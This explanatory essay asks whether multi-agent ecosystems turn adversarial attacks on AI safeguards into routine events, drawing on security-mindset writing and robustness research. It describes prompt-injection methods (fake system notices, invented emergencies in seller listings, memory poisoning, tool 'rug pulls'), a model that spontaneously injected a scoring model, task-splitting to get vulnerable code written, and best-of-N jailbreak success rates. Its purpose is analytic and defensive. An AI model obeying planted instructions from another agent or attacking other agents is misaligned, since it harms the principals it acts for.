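# Do Interacting AI Agents Make Adversarial Attack on AI Safeguards Routine?

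## AI agents, their safeguards and the security mindset

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a command line, email or a payment account. People and companies use agents to write software, answer customers and buy things, and agents that work for different people increasingly read each other's text. Developers give agents safeguards against harmful acts, but unusual inputs can defeat those safeguards. Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a program may run for years without fault until someone searches for an input that breaks it.

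### A sale between two agents

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade second-hand goods on behalf of 69 employees. *Project Deal* (2026) describes one of the sales. An agent working for an employee named Rowan advertised for a bike and mentioned a budget of up to $100. An agent working for another employee, Celine, offered a ten-year-old folding bike for around $75. Rowan's agent countered with $55, Celine's agent proposed $65, and Rowan's agent accepted. Neither agent checked with its human first.

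Rowan's and Celine's agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, with different instructions drawn from a short interview with each employee. Rowan and Celine are the principals in this exchange. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and an agent can have several. Anthropic, for example, counts itself, the businesses that build on Claude and the end users as Claude's principals. Rowan's agent has to read messages from Celine's agent to do its job, but Celine's agent is not one of its principals.

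A harmful input could enter at that point. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again, while the surrounding software turns each outcome into new input for the model. Celine's message arrives at the "observe" step as text, alongside the text of Rowan's instructions. Suppose it had contained an extra line, formatted like a system notice, saying that marketplace rules require buyers to pay their full budget. If Rowan's agent had obeyed and paid $100, the line would have been a successful prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

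*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where customers' agents bought from the agents of restaurants and contractors. Some restaurants' descriptions contained a fake system instruction to always choose that restaurant. A stronger version combined an invented emergency (an E. coli outbreak at one rival, an FBI investigation of the others) with an order not to contact those rivals. The injections had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, they often led agents to send every payment to the dishonest seller. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence of how the attack works and how widely models differ than of how today's agents would respond.

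In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan (2025) locate the weakness in the "observe" step. It lacks authentication and integrity, so nothing establishes who wrote a piece of text or whether someone has altered it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, they add that language models have no mechanism for marking some tokens, the units of text a model processes, as more privileged than others. If a developer wraps outside text in special delimiters, an attacker can include the delimiters too. Sonnet 4.5's result suggests that training can still teach a model to ignore most such text, but this learned tendency can have exceptions that a hard boundary would not.

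A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or rules forbid. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but they are not the same. The fake notice would be an injection but not a jailbreak, because paying $100 for a bicycle is an ordinary act and the only problem is that the order came from the wrong party. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon has jailbroken it without injecting anything, because the chatbot normally follows that user's instructions. A seller's message that got Rowan's agent to hand over Rowan's card number would probably count as both.

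"Adversarial input" is the wider term for any input that a person or process selects because it makes a system misbehave, whether or not anyone intended harm. Bansal and colleagues also gave sellers fake awards and customer reviews, which contained no hidden commands, and the weaker models paid those sellers more as well. If a seller keeps a line of text because buyers' agents choose badly after reading it, the line is an adversarial input.

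A safeguard is anything developers or users put in place to keep an AI system from harmful acts. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as trained values and refusals. Others are outside it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists sandboxes (sealed-off environments for the agent to run in), access limited to what the task requires, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and checks on inputs and outputs. Rowan could have relied on Claude's training to disregard orders from a seller, on a filter that scans messages for suspicious phrases, or on a payment system that blocks any bike purchase above $70. The training and the filter help only if they catch the attack, whereas the payment limit holds even if the attack fools the agent completely. Human approval of each deal would have been another safeguard. Anthropic's experiment did not include it, and the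 company noted that the experiment did not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

### How one agent's output becomes another's input

Direct messages like Celine's are the simplest channel. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another based on an "Agent Card" that lists the second agent's capabilities. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a more secure protocol, MCP's core specification does not define an identity for agents or a way for two agents to authenticate each other. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, also communicate by email and webhooks (automatic messages between web services). When two agents belong to different organisations, each organisation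 sees only its own side of the exchange. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) discusses this as a privacy problem, but it also makes attacks harder to trace.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with firms up to mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, but that agents acting for different people may meet through shared documents, calendars and codebases. In the OpenClaw project, for example, contributors use several kinds of coding agent in parallel to write much of the code, so an agent that opens the repository reads files and comments that other people's agents left.

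Text posted on a marketplace or forum can reach many agents at once. When a seller's agent writes a listing, it becomes input to every buyer's agent that searches the market. Posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, reach many readers in the same way. For a time, a flaw in the platform let anyone edit any existing post without logging in, so a post could change after a careful reader had vetted it.

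Web pages reach even more agents, since an agent can read them without taking part in any market or forum. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions embedded in pages, emails or PDFs that an agent retrieves. The attacker typically only needs to be able to supply or host some content.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. An agent decides which tool to use partly by reading its description, which may come from a public registry that strangers or their agents contribute to. Inspecting a tool before use is not enough, because its owner can change it afterwards. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of malicious attacks on agents, calls such a change a "rug pull".

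The last channel is stored memory, by which an agent's past reading becomes its own future input. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing instruction in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) to save certain things;
- compaction, when the agent condenses a long history to save space;
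- the conversion of past experience into reusable procedures.

An outsider can plant text in an agent's memory without direct access to it and without knowing which model the agent runs on. The text may then do nothing for several sessions until a later task retrieves it, and by then it looks like the agent's own notes.

An agent ecosystem consists of many agents with different principals or goals, linked through such channels. How much control anyone has over a link depends on the boundaries it crosses. An organisation can fully govern the links between its own agents and can cover links to partners by contract, but a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any such unknown agent may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first.

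### The security mindset

Security professionals have long worked on that assumption. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, begins with a toy ant farm that came with a card for the buyer to fill in with an address, so that the company could post the ants. A friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He also describes SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables as proof of ownership. He thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. He writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about "how things can be made to fail".

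Several readers objected in the comments that any competent engineer plans for failure. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, gave what seems the best reply. Cahalan argued that engineers plan for events nobody intends, such as a sideways force on a building that exceeds some limit, a flood that changes the soil or a lightning strike on a power line, whereas security deals with an intelligent party who looks for the weak spot and causes a failure on purpose. Cahalan also conceded that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, which is a good reason not to devote all resources to hypothetical attackers.

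Eliezer Yudkowsky made the distinction slightly differently in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue he wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. In it, a security expert tells a philanthropist that the "adversary" part matters less than the optimization part. Systems break when something selects for the inputs that break them, including inputs so rare that chance would never produce them. The selection need not be hostile. Adversarial optimization is therefore any search process that favours inputs on which a safeguard fails.

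Yudkowsky then splits the security mindset in two. The easier half, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is removing the assumptions the system's safety depends on. His example is a computer that has to check users' passwords.

An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Safety now depends on the assumption that nobody can read that part of the disk. The next idea is to encrypt the file, but the computer must decrypt it to check a password, so the key is also on the machine, where a thief may be able to steal it or trick the system into using it. Amber suggests that two hiding places are still better than one. Coral asks why not use seven, then explains that the chances of an attacker finding each key are not independent. An attacker who has read the encrypted file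 and the first key has probably bypassed the file system altogether and can get the other keys the same way.

The better solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. At login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still has nothing that the system will accept as a password. Coral would protect the file anyway, in case the hash has a secret flaw, and would "salt" each password (mix in a random value before hashing) to slow down the guessing of weak ones. Both measures are second lines of defence, since the hash itself doesn't depend on keeping the file secret.

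Hashing still leaves other assumptions in place, such as that users do not choose "password" as their password. Coral suggests writing down the whole story of why the system is safe, in factual statements that someone can check. "Nobody can guess the password" is too vague. Two better statements would be that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits means about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely possibilities, so a trillion guesses would find a given password about once in 1,100 attacks. The trillion-guess limit depends on three smaller claims: the system enforces a second between attempts, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. Together, those figures allow roughly 780 billion guesses. With the claims written out, a reader can see exactly which ones to question.

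The same habit applies to failures that look harmless. Yudkowsky borrows a case from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a 2008 blog post. Companies used to send automatic emails from invented addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements. The companies could have prevented this by foreseeing the particular trick, or by using only addresses they controlled, which required no foresight.

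Amber reasonably asks, more than once, whether these are two kinds of thinking or just worse and better ideas, and Coral admits that the categories are fuzzy. Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the conversation, and he offers no data for his claim that people without the deeper skill always fail at securing complex systems. The password example doesn't depend on that claim, because anyone can count the assumptions each design needs.

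In the bicycle sale, ordinary paranoia would mean filtering messages for phrases like "system instruction", and then for the next phrase that attackers try. The payment limit is closer to the hash, since it removes the need to assume that the agent will never fall for a message. But the analogy is limited because a login system never has to store the password, while a buyer's agent has to read what the seller writes and let it influence the price. Under the $70 limit, a seller could still use a clever message to sell Rowan a bad bike for $69. Some of the safety therefore has to come from the agent's own judgement, which depends on its alignment, the degree to which it acts as its developers and users intend.

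*AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, describes how much harder design becomes when something is searching for flaws. A bridge builder needs a design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs one that defeats every attack within an opponent's reach, and no record of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. The article applies the same scrutiny to AI mainly because a powerful AI would itself search for unforeseen ways to satisfy its goals. Researchers dispute whether alignment has an adversary in any other sense, but agent ecosystems could provide one in practice. The first question is whether interacting agents make adversarial inputs routine. If they do, the second is whether alignment must withstand only the inputs that an agent ordinarily meets or also those that a determined search would find.

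## The claim that alignment has no adversary, and the reply from agent ecosystems

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI. One concerned the security mindset. Pope doubted that intuitions from computer security tell us much about how to give an AI good values, because machine learning is even less like computer security than most fields are. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense and at worst opens a serious security hole. Researchers can also double a model's size, change nothing else and usually get a working model, often a more robust one.

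That last point is disputable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games at a superhuman level, are still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. In any case, a list of differences shows only that the comparison is weak, and Pope's main argument is more direct.

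Security is hard because attackers adapt. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks it has not seen before. Attackers try variations until they find one that gets through, then reuse it and build on it, and soon the filter stops almost none of the new attacks. Pope argues that alignment techniques face no such adversary. A technique that produces an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) does not adapt to defeat it. Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution. He suggests that developers could close most of the remaining gap by training several models and having them check one another, or by searching for inputs on which the models disagree.

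I̶t̶ is easy to miss that the two 99% figures measure different things.

The filter's figure is a share of inputs, while the alignment technique's is a share of training runs. A run can count as a success even if the resulting model fails on one input in a million. Pope gives a good reason to expect the share of successful runs to stay stable, but that share does not measure how often a model from a successful run will fail once people start choosing inputs for it. Cross-checking helps only if the models fail on different inputs, and models with similar training may fail on the same ones, much as one flaw in a file system can expose all seven of Coral's keys.

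Pope concedes that once a developer releases a model, some users will search for inputs that make it misbehave. In early 2023, ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, but a clever prompter could quickly get past them. Pope stresses that these attempts came from users, and that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaking itself.

He also accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. His answer is to avoid creating one, since he thinks it is probably impossible to build an AI that withstands every level of hostile intelligence. A model that knows it is vulnerable and prefers not to be manipulated can still avoid suspect inputs. People are not perfectly robust either, and they protect themselves in the same way. Pope expects a preference against being manipulated to be far easier to instil than perfect immunity.

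His case is therefore strongest for training, and he treats deployment separately. The more often a deployed AI meets people or agents who select the inputs they give it, the more that exception matters.

### Two older replies

Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in his 2017 dialogue for MIRI. Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that reads one kilobyte at a time, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. At a billion random inputs a second, it would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit a bad one, far longer than the age of the universe, but someone who understands the program may still be able to find one.

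Such a search need not be hostile, so it isn't enough for Pope to show that gradient descent isn't hostile. But Yudkowsky's reply only describes what happens if some process selects for failures, and it leaves open whether any such process acts on a trained model. Pope can accept the arithmetic and answer that gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, which is different from searching for inputs that break the model's values.

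*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the missing process is learning itself. A security assumption is either true or false, and developers are in danger only if it is false. But a learning system's task is to work out what is true. Suppose that developers delete every mention of a dangerous subject from the training data and assume that the model cannot learn it. A sufficiently capable learner might infer the subject from what is missing. The developers would then be safer with a less capable system, and the post calls any such situation adversarial, whatever the system's design.

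This argument explains how pressure could arise without an enemy, but a system can discover that an assumption is false and do nothing harmful as a result. Whether it does harm depends partly on its values, which Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about. The argument is also about superintelligence, so it gives much less reason to worry about a less capable agent, such as one that buys second-hand bicycles.

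*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that people who build systems among much stronger optimizers must put extra work into security, or the optimizers will take over what they build. A commenter replied that this situation might never arise. Human capabilities could grow alongside those of AI, for example, or each generation of aligned systems could help design the next. Developers would then need very low failure rates, but not protection against something that searches for failures. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether anything around a deployed AI is searching for its failures.

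### The ecosystem argument in six premises

Other AI agents are an obvious candidate for the adversary. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir compares releasing an AI to a child's first day at school. It is easier to keep a child well behaved in a class of one than in a class of thirty. Even if an alignment technique works before release, the AI then meets agents that push it towards bad acts, and many techniques offer no guarantees under that pressure. Testing is also harder, because testers have to search over combinations of situations and other agents' behaviour. If they simulate only hostile agents, they may prepare the AI for opponents it will rarely meet.

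The most developed theory of this kind is in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026). In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, each action in a given state leads to the next state with a fixed probability, whatever the agent's policy (its overall rule for choosing actions). After deployment, people, institutions and other AI systems observe the policy and adapt to it, so the same action in the same state may lead somewhere else. Trivedi and colleagues call this "endogenous non-stationarity". It is compatible with Pope's claim that nothing adapts during training, but it means test results may stop being a good guide soon after release. They add that the more aggressively a policy exploits a regularity, the faster others adapt and remove it.

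Their opening example is an imagined Friday evening in 2027. Booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure seats for their users, the restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. All of this can happen without any safeguard failing. Adaptation by other agents is therefore broader than adversarial optimization, and an argument about safeguards has to show that some of the adaptation is aimed at them, or at least finds their weak points.

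*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contain most of the material for such an argument. The numbered version below is a reconstruction that appears in neither work in this form.

1. Deployed agents take many of their inputs from agents with other principals or goals.
2. Some of those agents optimize, by intent or not, for outcomes that safeguards block.
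3. Their search is strong enough to find inputs on which the safeguards fail.
4. This happens often enough to be part of ordinary operation.
5. The failures include failures of alignment.
6. Nothing else cancels the pressure.

Therefore average-case robustness, a low failure rate on inputs drawn from ordinary use, does not suffice.

All six premises are compatible with what Pope says about training. The argument is that agents turn the exception he concedes for users into a normal condition of use. Training and deployment are also less separate than they look. Pope notes that ChatGPT became much harder to jailbreak after OpenAI trained it against the jailbreaks people had used. Developers who retrain a model this way are adapting to opponents who will adapt in turn.

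#### Inputs from other agents

Agent ecosystems exist. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, although some may be inactive or share a principal.

It is less clear how much of what a typical agent reads comes from such places. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, and the firms that Reid and colleagues spoke to in 2026 seldom connected agents on purpose. The best evidence would be logs from a sample of deployed agents, which researchers could use to measure what share of the text those agents act on came from agents outside their own organisation. If the share is tiny, or if nearly all of that text arrives in rigid formats with no room for free text, the argument fails.

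#### Optimization for blocked outcomes

Hammond and colleagues expect anyone who deploys agents that can exploit others, for instance by learning another agent's weaknesses over repeated dealings, to have large financial or political advantages. But they also think purely zero-sum situations are relatively rare, which means many agents will have something to gain from cooperating. Rowan's and Celine's agents, for example, disagreed about the price of the bike, but both sides wanted a sale.

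They also ran a small experiment on whether a model would attack another without being told to. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 120 invented documents that mentioned how prompt injections can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it attempted an injection in 4% of cases, and it got a score of 1,000 on a scale with a maximum of 10. When told that humans would score them, it never tried. The researchers had planted the technique, and the model was small and is now old, so the 4% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The difference between human and AI scorers is more informative, because it suggests that the model used the attack where it was likely to work.

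*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests a more general way to test this. One AI system is more likely to exploit another if it has an incentive to, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of the other's output. An experimenter could give two groups of current agents the same task, make only one group's reward depend on a counterpart's decision, and tell neither group to attack. If the group with that incentive produced more text that defeated the counterpart's safeguards, ordinary incentives would be enough to create the pressure. If neither group produced such text, the premise would depend on people deploying agents as deliberate attackers.

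#### The strength of the search

An agent's chance of finding a failure depends on how many attempts it gets, what feedback it receives after each one, how much it knows about its target and how much computing power it has. Tests before release may not cover attacks by agents, because red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, usually assumes a malicious human user, as Hammond and colleagues point out. A rival agent may have thousands of ordinary business exchanges in which to learn what works.

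A good test would give attacking agents the same access and budget as a real counterpart, then plot their success against the number of attempts, since a single success rate without that number would show very little. If the curve keeps climbing, the premise gains support. If it flattens near zero, the premise is false for agents with that budget, though one with a larger budget might still succeed.

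#### How often it happens

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day and one in 10,000 is an adversarial input. The agent will meet one about every ten days, and its operator should plan for that. If the rate is one in a billion, the agent will meet one about every 2,700 years, but a company with a million such agents will still see about one a day. Adversarial inputs this rare can therefore be part of "ordinary operation" for a large provider, even though a single user will probably never see one.

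Schroeder de Witt writes that worst-case adversarial behaviour can arise from interaction alone, without any infiltrator. The examples include agents that found unforeseen exploits in hide-and-seek and agents that learned to betray teammates in games with hidden roles. These agents learned in games that rewarded them for beating others. They show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it arises among language-model agents that book meetings and review code. Measuring that rate requires field data, ideally from many operators and from agents that are not especially tempting targets. *Agents of Chaos* notes that there is little empirical evidence about which failures emerge in practice. A low measured rate would count against the premise only if the operators could detect successful attacks.

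#### Failures of alignment

If a seller's message persuades Rowan's agent to overpay, the agent has acted against Rowan's preferences, so this could count as an alignment failure, whereas a bug in the payment system would not.

Some cases are harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, who paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a jailbroken Llama 2 70B, a weaker model without them. They split up the job of writing vulnerable code and sent each part to the model that could and would do it. This succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for individual models. The capable model might never have seen a request it should have refused. The combined system did something harmful, but this is weak evidence of a flaw in either model's response to an adversarial input.

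Clearer evidence that alignment has to hold against opponents would be cases in which an agent knows enough to recognise an act as harmful and would normally refuse it, but does it after reading an input that another agent selected. If nearly all failures turn out to involve false information, excessive permissions or divided tasks, agent ecosystems would still have a serious security problem, but the failures would be much weaker evidence for that claim.

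#### Forces that work the other way

The sixth premise is the easiest to challenge, because it rules out every countervailing force. Hammond and colleagues themselves describe how agents that exploit each other's weaknesses force each other to fix them. They take this mainly as a warning about agents acquiring dangerous capabilities, but the same process could produce better defences. They also suggest that designers could make a multi-agent system more robust than a single agent, such as by having some agents monitor others. The self-protective preferences Pope describes would help too, as would external controls like a payment limit.

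Schroeder de Witt doubts that such measures will be enough, because some threats come from interactions between agents, and securing each agent separately cannot remove them. For instance, several individually harmless requests might add up to an attack that no single agent would see in full.

An experiment could follow a population of agents as attackers and defenders both adapt. If attacks succeed less and less often, and the success rate stays low when attackers get new models, the premise is false for that population. It is probably more likely that defences would stop cheap attacks but not more expensive ones. Average-case robustness might then suffice for an agent that can spend at most $70, but not for one that controls a company's bank account.

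## Average-case and worst-case robustness

How far an operator can rely on average-case robustness depends on how much worse the worst case is than the average, and on how close to the worst case an opponent can get. Let f(x) be the probability that an agent does something its safeguards should prevent after reading the input x. It is a probability because a language model's output is partly random, so a message that fails the first time can work when sent again.

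The average-case failure rate is the mean of f over D, the distribution of inputs that arrive in ordinary use:

> average-case failure rate = E[f(x)], with x drawn from D

The worst-case failure rate is the largest value of f anywhere in a stated set of inputs S:

> worst-case failure rate = max f(x), over all x in S

Worst-case robustness in the strict sense means that this maximum is zero.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives the same pair of definitions for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. For images, S has a natural boundary. It contains every image that differs from the original by no more than a small, fixed amount. Messages from a seller's agent have no such boundary. S could be every text of up to 2,000 characters, or it could also include attachments and links. If S is too small, a system can be perfectly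 robust over it and still fail on inputs outside it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI, the character Coral says a security professional would ask what happens if a program built for one kilobyte of input gets a megabyte.

Robey and colleagues note that training a classifier for worst-case robustness makes it less accurate on ordinary data, and that the worst case is hard to find. They propose a compromise in which the classifier may fail on a small fraction ρ of the allowed changes to an input. If ρ is 1%, the classifier must be right on 99% of them. This standard is sensible for random noise but poor against an opponent who can search for the 1% on which the classifier may fail.

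### The bounded adversary

Real opponents fall between random noise and an all-powerful searcher. For an opponent with budget B, which covers attempts, knowledge, computing power and money, the relevant failure rate is the highest chance of success that any strategy within B can achieve. This equals the average-case rate if the opponent can only send one random input from D, and the worst-case rate if the opponent gets one attempt but knows f perfectly. More attempts can raise it further, since an input that works 10% of the time is more likely to succeed at least once in several tries than in one.

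The number of attempts an attacker can make also affects which attack works best, so a defender who ranks attacks by their first attempt may prepare for the wrong one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One used a model trained to write adversarial endings for harmful requests, and the other scrambled and recapitalised letters at random. The trained attacker did better with one attempt per request, but the scrambler had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the scrambler had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

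### What a search adds

A program's average-case and worst-case failure rates can be far apart. Coral's program has an average-case failure rate of 10⁻²³⁰⁰ on random inputs and a worst-case rate of 1.

The dialogue does not explain how an opponent would find a bad input, but a simple invented case shows one way. Suppose an input is a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, and is bad when 7,668 particular bits have particular values. The other 332 bits can be anything, so there are 2³³² bad inputs, or about 10¹⁰⁰, as in Coral's example. If the program gives no sign of trouble until all 7,668 bits are right, an opponent who knows nothing else about it can only guess. But if the program runs very slightly longer for each correct bit, the opponent can flip one bit at a time and keep the flips that lengthen the run. This takes about 8,000 attempts, or eight millionths of a second at a billion attempts a second.

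Few real programs leak information so neatly, but the example suggests that an opponent's strength depends much more on what it learns from each attempt than on how many attempts it can make; an opponent who has read the source code, for instance, might need only one attempt.

### Volume and selection

Most of the failures that worry AI developers are far more likely than 10⁻²³⁰⁰, and a large number of interactions is enough to produce them. If an agent fails once in a million interactions, ten million interactions will produce about ten failures with no opponent involved. The chance of no failures is about one in 22,000.

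For n independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred tries at 1% each have a 63% chance of at least one success, and so do a million tries at one in a million each. The expected number of successes in both cases is exactly one, but the chance is lower than 100% because some batches contain more than one success and others none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the second case to illustrate daily harm from a deployed model and treats the probability and the expected number as equal. They are approximately equal only when the expected number is well below one.

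Their experiments show how repeating a question raises the chance of getting a harmful answer. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without using a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, the answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

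Varying the wording of a question can produce the same failures in far fewer attempts. Angell and colleagues also had another model rewrite each question 25 times in ordinary language, without trying to make the rewrites adversarial, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. One question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering it harmfully was about one in a million, but the chance rose to 19% for the worst rewrite, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". Someone would have to repeat the original question about a million times to expect one harmful answer, whereas trying each of the 25 rewrites once would give them at least a 19% chance of getting one, even if they didn't know which rewrite was the worst.

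Developers need different tools for the two problems. Finding a one-in-a-billion failure by plain sampling takes about a billion runs, so researchers use importance sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights until the failure becomes common, sample from the altered model, then discount each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model fails in a tenth of its runs, and the original was ten million times less likely to produce each failing output, the estimate is one in 100 million. They tested the method on two small models, using events as rare as one in a billion whose true probabilities they could check. For the rarest events in one of their test sets, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

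Average-case testing estimates how often ordinary inputs lead to failure. Red-teaming searches for inputs that cause failure, but Yang and colleagues point out that finding one does not establish how frequently the failure occurs. A developer with a long list of successful attacks may therefore not know whether any of them will ever occur. An accurate failure rate on ordinary inputs also doesn't show what a search would find.

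### Forecasting the worst query

A test set of 1,000 queries will probably not contain the worst query that 100,000 users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how bad that query will be. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, which is f(x) for that behaviour, and they use it to define three kinds of risk:

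- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries;
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold;
- aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores behave like the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution. The top score then rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the top-scoring query has p = 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase divides k by the same factor.

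Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (k = 6) and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (k = 4). A developer who stopped there would have seen nothing alarming. But the tenfold increase in queries divided k by 1.5. If that pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 queries should have k of about 2.7, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should have k of about 1.8, or one in 60.

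To test this, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured how likely Claude models of the time were to answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work.

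The method also worked without hostile queries. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary jobs, such as helping with sales or medicine. They forecast how strongly the worst prompt would push the model towards power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Variety in developers' prompts can apparently produce extreme cases on its own, though these answers may not reliably predict what an agent would do.

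The main limitation is that test queries and deployment queries came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adjust their queries in response to the model, which would break the forecast. One reason they give for not relying on optimization instead is that it can find failures too rare to matter in practice. That objection is fair if nobody is selecting inputs, but if other agents are selecting them, a failure that would never occur by chance may become the one they all use.

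### Why real attempts are not independent

The 63% figure for a hundred tries assumes that each try has a 1% chance of success, regardless of the others. Measured success rates usually don't fit this assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong prompt injection succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, whereas 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

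One likely reason is that some targets are harder to break than others. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time on average. If each try has a 1% chance of working on every target, a hundred tries at each will break about 63% of them. But if each try has a 10% chance on a tenth of the targets and no chance on the rest, a hundred tries at each will break nearly all of that tenth, and the success rate can't rise above 10%.

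Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of variation in real jailbreaking data. For any single harmful request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over many requests shrinks much more slowly, because a few very resistant requests account for a growing share of it. The average can then follow a power law, which *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported in 2024 but did not explain.

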